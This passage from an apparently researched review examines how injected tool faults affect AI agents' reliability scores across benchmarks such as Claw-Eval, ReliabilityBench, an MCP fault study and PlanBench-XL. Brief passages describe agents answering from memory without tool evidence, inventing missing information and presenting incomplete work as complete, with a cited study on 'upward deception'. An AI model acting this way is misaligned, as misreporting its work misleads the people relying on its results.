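The assumption of independent runs matters most for pass^3 and pass@3. If an injector replays the same faults in all three runs, or a real service stays down for an afternoon, the runs tend to fail together. For the same mean success, pass^3 is then higher than it would be if the runs were independent, and pass@3 is lower. If the three runs always share an outcome, both equal mean success.

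### The Claw-Eval experiment

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured pass^3 and pass@3 while injecting faults. The experiment used the 161 of the suite's 300 tasks that cover practical office work. Many of these require the agent to operate simulated services such as mail, calendars and customer records. Each agent attempted each task three times at each of four fault rates (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6).

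The injector disturbed calls to simulated services at random, independently for each call. Of the faults, 35% were "too many requests" errors, 35% were internal server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds. At the highest fault rate, about 42% of calls to these services returned an error and another 18% were slow. The faults were transient, because each retry got a new random draw, and failed calls returned explicit errors.

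Ye and colleagues plot results for Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai. As the fault rate rose from 0 to 0.6, pass@3 stayed nearly flat while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded nearly twice as much as GLM 5 Turbo, although their pass^3 scores without faults were only about a point apart. Other models the team tested the same way lost an average of 3.1 points of pass@3 and 9.3 points of pass^3.

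Ye and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the most resilient. Its pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, and the difference between its pass@3 and pass^3 grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. Converted into numbers of tasks, these percentages give:

| Tasks passed by Claude Opus 4.6 | No faults | Fault rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| In all three runs | 114 | 91 |
| In one or two runs | 16 | 33 |
| In no run | 31 | 37 |
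| Total | 161 | 161 |

Pass@3 fell by only six tasks, which may be chance. The number of tasks with mixed results doubled.

The scoring rule may account for part of the fall. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75. The score is 80% task completion and 20% recovery from faults, but any run that breaks a safety rule gets zero. Recovery is the share of disturbed tool types from which the agent later got a successful response, and a run without faults automatically gets full marks for it. Suppose an agent earns 0.70 for completion. Without faults, it scores 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76 and passes. If it did the same work but never got a successful response from one of two disturbed tool types, it would score 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66 and fail. Some runs may therefore have failed under faults even though the agent completed as much of the task as it would have without them.

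### Did the faults reduce consistency or capability?

Ye and colleagues conclude that error injection mainly degrades consistency and leaves peak capability largely intact. The first claim is an accurate description, since Claude Opus 4.6 gave mixed results on twice as many tasks. But the invented agent with 14 calls produced the same pattern when only its chance of success in each run changed. We need mean success to tell whether capability in the ordinary sense fell.

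The team plotted pass@3 and pass^3 against the fault rate but did not plot mean success, though the task counts give a range for it. Without faults, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 114 tasks in all three runs, which makes 342 successes, and the 16 tasks with mixed results add one or two each. The total is 358 to 374 successes in 483 runs, or 74% to 77%. At a fault rate of 0.6, the same calculation gives 306 to 339 successes, or 63% to 70%. Mean success therefore fell by about 4 to 14 percentage points.

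So faults did lower the agent's capability, if capability means the average success rate. *Claw-Eval* uses "peak capability" to mean pass@3, which barely changes when a strong agent's average success rate falls by this much. The reported falls in pass^3 are not reliability gaps either, and the 24-point figure isn't comparable with gaps from tests that measure mean success.

The same limits allow a rough estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from an error. It averaged 14 tool calls per fault-free run. If all of them went to the simulated services and delays did no harm, its recovery probability under the simple model is 97% to 99% per error. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some calls went to built-in tools that were not subject to fault injection, but the agent still seems to have recovered from nearly every error.

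Pass^3 can also change more than pass@3 when no faults are injected. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests a repair loop that turns an agent's mistakes into lessons for later runs. On the same 161 Claw-Eval tasks, the loop raised pass@3 by 6.8 points, from 73.9% to 80.7%, and pass^3 by 13.0 points, from 51.6% to 64.6%.

The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 can widen even when a model improves on both. Ye and colleagues also ran the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks without faults. It scored 91.3% on pass@3 and 75.2% on pass^3, beating its predecessor on both, but the difference grew from 10 to 16 points. For three independent runs, this difference is the mean over tasks of 3p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. That is three quarters of the amount by which outcome consistency falls short of 1. The difference grows when tasks' success rates move closer to 50%, whether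 by rising or falling.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by mean success to measure robustness across runs separately. But if all tasks are equally hard, this ratio equals mean success squared, so it still falls whenever mean success does. For the invented agent, it drops from 0.90 to 0.68 at a fault rate of 0.2.

If faults harmed only consistency, mean success would stay the same while outcomes became more random, and the selective agent would behave like the erratic one. Its pass^3 would fall from 60% to 22%, but its pass@3 would rise from 60% to 94%, because it would sometimes succeed at tasks it used to fail every time. In *Claw-Eval*, pass@3 did not rise for Claude Opus 4.6, and it fell on average for the additional models. Faults therefore probably made individual runs less likely to succeed, which in turn reduced consistency.

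*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers a better way to report such results, although it wasn't designed for fault injection. It measures capability by mean success and reliability by success in every run, and sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. It also compares each task across settings, including the number of successful runs. Comparing clean and faulty runs this way would show whether faults stopped an agent from solving some tasks every time, and how much that lowered its average success.

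More runs per task would also help, because three runs can't reliably distinguish a task that a model completes 70% of the time from one it completes 95% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks. The obstacle is cost, since three runs of 161 tasks at four fault rates already take 1,932 runs per model, or about $1,200 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the $0.63 that Ye and colleagues report for an average run without faults.

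## How much performance do agents lose to brief faults that announce themselves?

A fault that produces an error message and then clears should be the easiest kind for an agent to handle, because the agent only has to try again.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a task needs n successful tool calls, each attempt fails with probability f, and the agent or its harness makes up to m attempts at each call. If the attempts are independent, a call fails for good with probability f^m, so all n calls succeed with probability

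(1 − f^m)^n

For a task that needs 14 calls, at a fault rate of 0.2, this gives:

| Attempts allowed per call | Chance that one call fails for good | Chance that all 14 calls succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 98% |

Retries also add few calls. With three attempts allowed, the average call takes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 attempts, so the 14 calls take about 17 attempts. But if the model makes the retries itself, those 17 attempts exceed a cap such as Kraishan's 15 calls.

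Three attempts per call are enough only when the fault rate is moderate. At the 42% error rate in Claw-Eval's harshest setting, all 14 calls would succeed only 34% of the time.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first, which is often untrue. A service that refuses a request because it has received too many will probably refuse another sent a moment later. Suppose one fault in ten outlasts all three attempts and the rest behave as before. A call then fails for good with probability 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), or 2.7%, and the chance that all 14 calls succeed drops from 89% to 68%. Engineers therefore make programs wait longer before each new attempt, a practice called exponential backoff.

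### Scores near the ceiling

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in its version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. It used 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA, which agents answer by browsing the web, running code and reading files. It also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

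The Princeton team ran every task five times without disturbance to establish each agent's normal accuracy. It then ran the tasks with an injector that triggered a fault on 20% of calls, drawn from this mix:

| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Internal server error | 25% |
| "Too many requests" | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete or truncated answer | 5% |
| Malformed answer | 3% |
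| Empty answer | 2% |

The top four produce an explicit error, so 90% of the faults were clearly signalled. An agent might mistake a truncated or empty answer for a real one.

The team's measure, fault robustness, is stressed success divided by nominal capability, with a cap at 1:

fault robustness = min(S / C, 1)

The invented agent from the earlier sections scores 0.80. Capping scores at 1 makes an average over many agents slightly exaggerate the loss. Even if faults did no harm, some agents would by chance do better with faults than without them, and others would do worse. The cap lowers the score to 1 in the first case but leaves it unchanged in the second.

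Even so, the losses were small. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents had a fault robustness of 0.95 or more, and the mean was 0.97.

Rewording the instructions hurt performance more. The team had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hasty user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. The corresponding ratio for these versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.86. The team calls this counterintuitive, since the models handled technical failures but did worse when the wording changed superficially.

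Results for individual models show that the ratio has little to do with general ability. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that a model from April 2026 solves 79.5% of the tasks and loses nothing to faults. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports the same ratio for a model from March 2024 that solves 20.5%. Claude 3 Haiku solves only about 5 of 26 tasks, so one task more or less would change its ratio by almost 0.2. A weak agent also probably solves mainly short tasks, where it encounters few faults.

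GPT-5.2 is the main exception to the high scores. It has a ratio of 1.00 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but only 0.62 on GAIA:

| | Clean accuracy | Ratio under faults | Ratio under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
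| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.2 scored about 13 percentage points lower on GAIA when faults were injected. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because one pass through the 165 questions should typically miss the model's true average by about 3 points, judging by how much its results varied between clean runs. When tested separately with its reasoning effort set to medium, the same model kept at least 95% of its accuracy, as did every other agent in Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA. The paper doesn't explain the exception, but it does show that a model can withstand faults with one set of tools and settings and lose a third of its successes with another.

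Two other agents had combined ratios of 0.88 and 0.92. Neither fell below 0.95 on GAIA, so their losses must have come mostly from τ-bench, where their ratios can't have been higher than about 0.81 and 0.89. This isn't strong evidence of a weakness, because τ-bench had only 26 tasks. An agent that normally solves 15 of them would have a ratio of 0.80 if it failed three of those 15.

The harness may matter as much as the model. In an earlier set of results, in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, only 7 of 12 agents scored 0.95 or above, compared with 14 of 15 in the final version. Between the two versions, the team repaired its GAIA harness. Before that, a missing software import had made every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet fail, and agents could find the correct answers in a file or on websites that hosted the benchmark. The final version also added four newer models, but 10 of the other 11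 agents reached 0.95 too, so the new models don't explain the improvement. The repairs probably account for part of it and chance for some of the rest.

### Most faults never reached the model

The appendix to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* shows that the fault injector itself did most of the retrying, so a fault rate of 0.2 was less severe for the agents than it sounds. Without any retries, an agent would complete 14 calls at that rate only 4% of the time, as the table of retries shows.

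The paper describes retries as something the agent may do. In its pseudocode, however, they take place inside the function that wraps each call, before anything returns to the agent. When a fault occurs, the function makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. After each failed attempt it pauses for a fraction of a second. The agent receives an error only if all three fail:

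0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agents saw about one fault in ten, on roughly 2% of their calls. A model that itself repeated a failed call would have had a 98% chance of success.

This limits how low the ratio could go. A run of five calls would have no visible fault 90% of the time, and a run of 14 calls 74% of the time. Even an agent that failed every task in which it saw an error would therefore score about 0.90 on five-call tasks and 0.74 on 14-call tasks. The agents' score of 0.97 is higher than both, so they evidently handled many of the errors they saw. But the score is also close to 1 partly because the test's design leaves most runs without a visible fault.

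Rewording did more harm than faults, but it also reached the model more often. Every run had a reworded instruction, whereas perhaps one run in ten or one in four had a fault, depending on the number of calls. The results therefore don't show that models find a misspelt request harder to handle than a timeout.

The scores can still be valid as a measurement of a whole system, since many production harnesses retry failed calls and a customer doesn't care which component recovered. The Princeton result is best read as the loss that remains after a retry layer has absorbed nine in ten faults. It doesn't measure how well a real service recovers within three attempts, because the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 were set in the injector.

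The team warns that its tests cover only a small part of the faults agents meet in deployment, and that it used a single harness for each benchmark. It found no systematic relationship between robustness to faults and the difficulty of GAIA's questions. This is consistent with low exposure to faults in the test, although harder questions tend to need more calls.

### Two years of models

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. The overall reliability score consists mostly of measures unrelated to broken tools, so it can't show whether agents are getting better at handling them.

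Overall reliability is the mean of three scores: consistency, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness. Robustness is the mean of three ratios, one each for faults, rewording and format changes such as renamed data fields. Fault robustness therefore makes up one ninth of the total. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has the lowest overall reliability, at 0.69 against 0.87 for the highest-scoring agent, but its fault robustness is 1.00 on both benchmarks.

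The trend the Princeton team reports is real for consistency. For brief tool faults, the study can't detect a trend in either direction among the agents that already score the maximum, and their scores can't rise any further. To find out whether newer models recover better, a tester would have to let more faults through or give the agents longer tasks.

### Separating faults from rewording

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* tested rewording and faults on the same tasks, with an injector that passed its errors straight to the agent. It combines the two with repeated runs in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k over all tasks when the tester rewords instructions at intensity ε and injects faults at intensity λ. The experiment measured six points on this surface, using three levels of rewording (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two levels of faults (0 and 0.2), with k fixed at 2.

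The test ran two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model was tested with two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. Running every combination twice made 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested individual types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

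The most prominent result, a fall in Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, measures the effect of rewording the instructions, not of faults. With the original instructions, 155 of 160 runs succeeded, compared with 141 of 160 at the strongest level of rewording. Half the runs in each group had faults switched on, so the 96.9% isn't the model's fault-free success rate either. GPT-4o's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 95.0% to 88.8%.

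Gupta reports that ReAct lost 7.5 percentage points between the two fault levels and Reflexion lost 10. These figures probably pool all three levels of rewording, in which case they amount to 9 and 12 runs out of 120.

The losses with the original instructions must have been smaller. ReAct failed only 2 of its 80 runs with those instructions, and 40 of the 80 had faults. Even if both failures happened in the runs with faults, the loss was only 5 points. Reflexion failed 3 of 80, so its loss was at most 7.5 points. Most of the damage from faults therefore occurred on tasks that Gupta had also reworded, which suggests that faults and rewording make each other's effects worse.

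The losses of 7.5 and 10 points also include harm from faults that gave no error. At this level, the injector disturbed 17.5% of calls. Half of the disturbances were timeouts or rate limits, and the other half altered the tool's answer by cutting it short, serving outdated data or changing its format.

Some of the paper's broader claims go further than these results. Gupta claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40%, and advises readers to expect 70 to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The largest fall on the measured surface, with faults and rewording combined, is from 96.9% to 84.0%, an overstatement of 15%. Larger losses may well occur in production, but none appeared in this experiment.

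Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 8.75 points to faults, averaged over the two designs (21 of 240 runs), and the same amount to the strongest rewording (14 of 160). For this model, the results don't support another claim, that faults degrade performance more steeply than rewording does.

### Timeouts, rate limits and self-review

The 320 additional runs tested one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each condition:

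| Faults injected | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Partial answers only | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

The differences between these faults could be due to chance, though Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that a mixture does less because variety helps agents adapt. Rate limits and the mixture differ by only two runs. Rate limits and timeouts differ by four, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five if the two faults were equally harmful. The 80 runs also aren't fully independent, because they repeat the same 20 tasks.

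Rate limits may be harder for agents because of how the error is worded. In Gupta's injector, a timeout and a soft rate limit both return an error in place of the result and allow a later attempt to succeed, but the model reads different text. Gupta observed agents abandoning tasks after a rate-limit error instead of retrying, and a model could reasonably take "too many requests" as an instruction to stop. With real services, an immediate retry may also be the wrong response to a rate limit. The hypothesis deserves a larger test that includes a fault-free condition for comparison, which the 320 runs lack.

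The comparison of ReAct with Reflexion has similar limits. With faults switched on, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 visible errors (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion also made more extra calls per fault, 1.8 against 1.2. Gupta infers that reviewing one's own failures may amplify the effect of faults. This could be right, since Reflexion looks for a mistake in its own reasoning even when the failure was caused by a timeout. But a difference in recovery rates this large would appear by chance about one time in eight, and the number of runs lost, which matters more, differed by only three, 9 against 12. The evidence gives no reason to prefer Reflexion, the more complicated design, but it doesn't establish that ReAct is more robust.

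### Short tasks hide imperfect recovery

In both studies, brief, signalled faults usually lowered an agent's performance by only a few percentage points. Kraishan's experiment supports this with much more frequent faults, since timeouts occurred in almost every run but barely lowered agreement with clean runs. A drop of about ten points in mean success is plausible only at far higher fault rates, such as the highest in Claw-Eval.

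However, the tasks in these tests are mostly short. In Gupta's fault-free runs, ReAct averaged about four tool calls. The formula from the previous section shows what happens to the same agent on a longer task. If r is the probability of recovering from one fault, the agent keeps a share (1 − f × (1 − r))^n of its nominal capability. At a fault rate of 0.1:

| Recovery per fault | 4 calls | 14 calls | 50 calls |
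|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 75% | 36% |
| 90% | 96% | 87% | 61% |
| 98% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The difference between mediocre and excellent recovery is 7 points on a four-call task and 54 points on a 50-call task. A test with 80 runs could easily miss the 7-point difference.

Estimates of r vary widely. Gupta's count gives 67% to 81%, but the runs with a single type of fault suggest higher values. If 17.5% of calls fail and each run makes roughly four calls, 80 runs would contain about 60 faults. The agents failed only one run with timeouts and five with rate limits, which implies that they recovered from at least 98% of timeouts and at least 92% of rate limits. Gupta's count comes partly from reworded tasks, and a fault recorded as unrecovered may not always have ruined the task. For the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, the Claw-Eval results suggest 97% to 99%.

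The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a capable agent loses little to brief, signalled faults if something in the system retries the call, the fault clears before the attempts run out, and the task doesn't need many dozens of calls. Retrying must also be safe, because a timeout can arrive after the tool has already acted, as in Xu's experiments with lost replies.

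## What happens when a tool stays broken?

The retry arithmetic for brief faults relied on each attempt having a fresh chance of success. A permanent fault removes that chance. If an operator has retired the flight-search tool, the second call fails for the same reason as the first, and so does the hundredth. Allowing more attempts per call only increases the number of calls the agent wastes. One retry is still sensible, because an agent often can't tell a permanent fault from a brief one. After that, the agent needs to do something else:

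- Use another tool that does the same job, such as a second flight-search service.
- Make a new plan that avoids the missing step. If the traveller flew the same route last month, the old itinerary may contain a flight number that the agent can try to hold directly.
- Deliver the part of the task that doesn't depend on the broken tool, and label what is missing.
- Report that it can't complete the task, and why.

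*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, gives criteria for the last two. When a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent must either report the failure and state that it can't complete the task, or clearly label any output it couldn't verify. An agent fails these criteria if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete, or if it invents the missing information.

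### A fault mix built from bug reports

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tests agents almost entirely with permanent faults. Its software, MCP-Injector, can disturb a tool call in six ways:

| Fault | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the result | 13.7% |
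| Silent drop | Never answers | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before answering | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Alters characters in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The shares come from reports of real incidents. In September 2025 the team collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) from each. After it removed duplicates, build problems and threads not in English, 57,240 threads remained. GPT-4o sorted these by kind of failure and how long it lasted. Two senior researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration.

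About three quarters of the threads described no failure. Of the rest, 13,824 described a fault whose kind and duration were clear. Of these faults, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were transient. People seldom file a bug report about a fault that has already cleared, so the mix probably overstates permanent faults. The team therefore presents it as a stress test, which may not match real use.

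The experiment used 25 tasks, each built around the tools of a single server, such as a unit converter or a map service. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, attempted them in three harnesses: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and a plan-and-execute harness from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the method for generating the tasks. Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector idle and three times with faults:

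25 tasks × 2 models × 3 harnesses × 3 conditions × 3 repetitions = 1,350 runs

GPT-4o mini graded each finished run five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the team kept the median. Unfinished runs received 0.

### Most runs finished, but with poor answers

Faults lowered the mean task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a fall of 4.85 points (95% interval 4.48 to 5.22). Yet 420 of the 450 runs with faults (93%) still finished, compared with 441 of 450 (98%) when the injector was idle, so an operator who monitored only whether runs ended normally would have seen a drop of about 5 percentage points. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the score fell by 57%. These scores are grades for quality, not success rates, so the fall can't be converted into a reliability gap in percentage points.

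The team sorted the 450 runs with faults into six outcomes:

- **Partial degradation** (56%): the agent finished the task, but with much lower quality.
- **Unaffected** (7% to 19%, depending on the model and harness): the score stayed high.
- **Non-completion** (30 runs): the agent ran out of time or turns, or crashed.
- **Tool bypass** (27 runs): the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools.
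- **Graceful degradation**: the agent acknowledged the problem and fell back on an alternative.
- **Catastrophic completion**: the agent finished with an answer that had no useful content.

Faults weren't the main reason agents bypassed tools. The same rule flagged 21 runs with the injector idle and 16 with no injector. Only the OpenAI harness showed an increase, from 3 runs to 9, which could be chance. In 17 of the 27 cases the agent called no tool, so it never encountered a fault. To stop such answers from inflating the results, the team also calculated a score that gives no credit for tasks completed without appropriate tool use. This score fell by 63%, compared with 58% for the uncorrected score.

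The rule probably misses some answers given from memory. In one run, the tool for finding academic conferences denied access, and the agent listed upcoming AI conferences from memory. The judge gave it 9.4 for completing the task and 9.8 for appropriate tool use, so the run counts as unaffected.

### In most runs, every tool was down

Much of the damage comes from how the injector applies faults. It draws one fault from the mix at the first tool call of a run. If that fault is permanent, it also affects every later call, whichever tool the agent chooses. Based on the weights in the mix, about 73% of runs that call a tool would receive only errors or no response, and another 16% only badly corrupted results. The logs are consistent with this, since the average number of faults per run roughly equalled the average number of tool calls in all three harnesses.

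In most runs, then, neither switching tools nor making a new plan that used the same server could help. The agent could still answer from memory or report the problem. This also explains why faults after the first made little difference. Among finished runs with at least one fault, each additional fault changed the score by only 0.06 points, and if anything raised it.

The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is best read as the effect of losing a whole server, and its size depends on how much of the task a model can do without that server. Scores fell by only 19% on the unit-conversion task, since a model can do the calculations itself, but by 97% on a task that needed live data on gaming trends.

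The same limitation affects the comparison of model sizes. The team concludes that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", because gpt-oss-120b kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than gpt-oss-20b. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. With faults, the larger model finished fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of that difference was also present without faults. Its finished answers scored slightly higher, 3.68 against 3.26. Being better at finding alternatives makes little difference when nearly every tool is down, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger models recover better when an alternative exists.

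Differences between harnesses were also uncertain. LangChain lost the least, 4.26 points in the team's statistical model. The MCP-Bench harness lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (95% interval 0.01 to 1.86), and the OpenAI harness lost 0.84 more than LangChain (−0.08 to 1.77). The team did not correct these intervals for multiple comparisons and calls the evidence suggestive. Agents in the MCP-Bench harness make more calls, so they also met far more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI.

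Agents' behaviour differed clearly between harnesses. After a disturbed call, agents in the MCP-Bench harness tried a different tool 68% of the time. LangChain and OpenAI agents made no further call in 44% and 49% of cases, and answered with the information they already had. These results can't show which response is better, because the next tool usually had the same fault.

The agents also did not seem to recognise when a fault was permanent. The team examined reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b in the MCP-Bench harness and found none in which the model distinguished permanent faults from temporary ones. The model usually guessed that its parameters were wrong, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a related tool. In 38 runs an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one agent made 12 consecutive retries. In another run, an agent valuing cars noted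 that all three of its tools had denied access and considered stopping, but carried on until it had used up its turns.

### Comparing the loss with the best attainable score

If a fault removes a tool that a task requires, no agent can complete the task, however well it handles faults, so the failure reflects the test rather than the agent. A fairer comparison measures agents against the best attainable score, which is the share of tasks that can still be completed correctly with the faults in place.

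Take the invented agent that solves 90 of 100 tasks when its tools work. Suppose permanent faults make 30 tasks unsolvable and leave the other 70 with at least one route:

| | 30 tasks with no route left | 70 tasks with a route left | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with working tools | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Best attainable with faults | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Solved with faults | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The ordinary reliability gap is 90 − 50 = 40 points, which has two parts:

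C − S = (27 − 0) + (63 − 50) = 27 + 13

No agent could have kept the 27 successes on tasks that became unsolvable. The other 13 points were lost on tasks that the agent normally solves and could still have solved, so that loss was avoidable. Even a flawless agent would fall from 100 to 70 in this test, a gap of 30 points.

The agent keeps 50/90, or 56%, of its nominal capability, but reaches 50/70, or 71%, of the best attainable score. It failed 7 of the 70 solvable tasks even with working tools, so its fault tolerance, measured against its own clean result on those tasks, is higher still, at 50/63, or 79%.

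The 30 unsolvable tasks should be scored separately, on whether the agent honestly reports the problem. Suppose the agent does so on 24 of them and makes up an answer on the other 6, while a second agent also solves 50 tasks but makes up answers to all 30 unsolvable ones. Ordinary accuracy would rate the two agents equally, although the second is much more dangerous to rely on. The honesty score should not be combined with accuracy, because an agent that gave up on every task would get full marks on the unsolvable ones.

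Brief faults rarely need this correction, since the tool works again on a retry. When a fault is permanent, tasks that have become unsolvable can account for most of the measured loss, and studies differ in whether they correct for them. ToolMaze separates unsolvable tasks from solvable ones, but ToolMisuseBench doesn't, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* doesn't report an attainable score.

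Other testers avoid the problem by making all their tasks solvable or all unsolvable. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes unsolvable tasks, in which it disables every tool that could read a file the agent needs and checks whether the agent admits that it couldn't do the work. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept every task in *PlanBench-XL* solvable by leaving at least one route open.

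### Blocked tools with a route left open

PlanBench-XL has 327 tasks set in the records of a simulated retailer. In one of them, the agent receives the number of a delivery attempt and must find the account that paid for the order. A valid route takes eight tool calls, from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, a return request, its review, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and the account. Every task needs at least five calls, and the agent is allowed up to 100 steps.

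The benchmark has 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list, so it has to search for tools by describing the information it has or wants. Only 185 are core tools, while 925 are unreliable variants whose descriptions state the problem and 555 are replacements for blocked tools.

Before a blocked run, a program works out the valid routes through the task and picks tools to block so that at least one route survives. Whenever the agent's search would have found a blocked tool, it finds three replacements instead:

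- a tool that looks the same but returns an error
- a tool that looks the same but returns an impossible value, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool with a similar name that does a different job, as its description makes clear

The same tools are blocked for every model, and they stay blocked for the whole task. The prompt tells the agent that a valid route exists. An answer counts as correct only if the agent also obtained the requested kind of information from a working tool, so guessing doesn't help.

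Liu and colleagues first ran ten models without blocking:

| Model | Accuracy without blocking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.07% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |

They then blocked an increasing share of the routes for four models. All four did worse as fewer routes remained. GPT-5.4 fell from 51.90% to about 30% when one route was left, and to 11.36% when the only route left was the longest.

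Every task remained solvable, so a perfect agent would still have scored 100%. None of the loss of 20 to 40 points can be explained by impossible tasks.

Some of this drop may not be a failure to handle faults. The surviving route may be longer than the one the agent would normally take, and accuracy falls on tasks with longer routes even when nothing is blocked. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the agent an environment that contained only the surviving route and no broken tools. If GPT-5.4 also scored about 11% there, the long route would be the main difficulty.

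The agents' records suggest that they had trouble changing plans. Liu and colleagues looked at calls in failed runs with blocking that brought the agent no closer to an answer. In 71.1% of these calls, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward but called something else. Visible errors had a limited effect. Agents never passed an error message on as if it were data, though they sometimes kept looking for tools to use after the failed one. The replacements that returned impossible values without an error did more harm.

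The four models also ended their failed runs in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 80.6% of its failures under blocking, despite being told that a solution existed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 65.9% and 71.7% of their failures, respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1% of its failures.

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents that give up too early would do better if prompted to continue. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they added a message saying that the answer didn't appear to be correct and that the agent should keep exploring. Even with up to five such messages per task, most models gained less than 5 percentage points and stayed far below their accuracy without blocking. The test was generous, because the message revealed that the answer was wrong, and nobody would know that in actual use.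 The agents evidently needed a better choice of what to try next more than extra attempts.

### Recognising that a task can't be done

Giving up was a mistake in PlanBench-XL, but it is the right response when a task can't be completed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with tasks from four existing benchmarks. The researchers had three strong models solve the tasks, then removed the tools that all the successful runs had in common. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were. The rest of those checked could still be solved with another tool, so even this careful method gives a slightly wrong ceiling.

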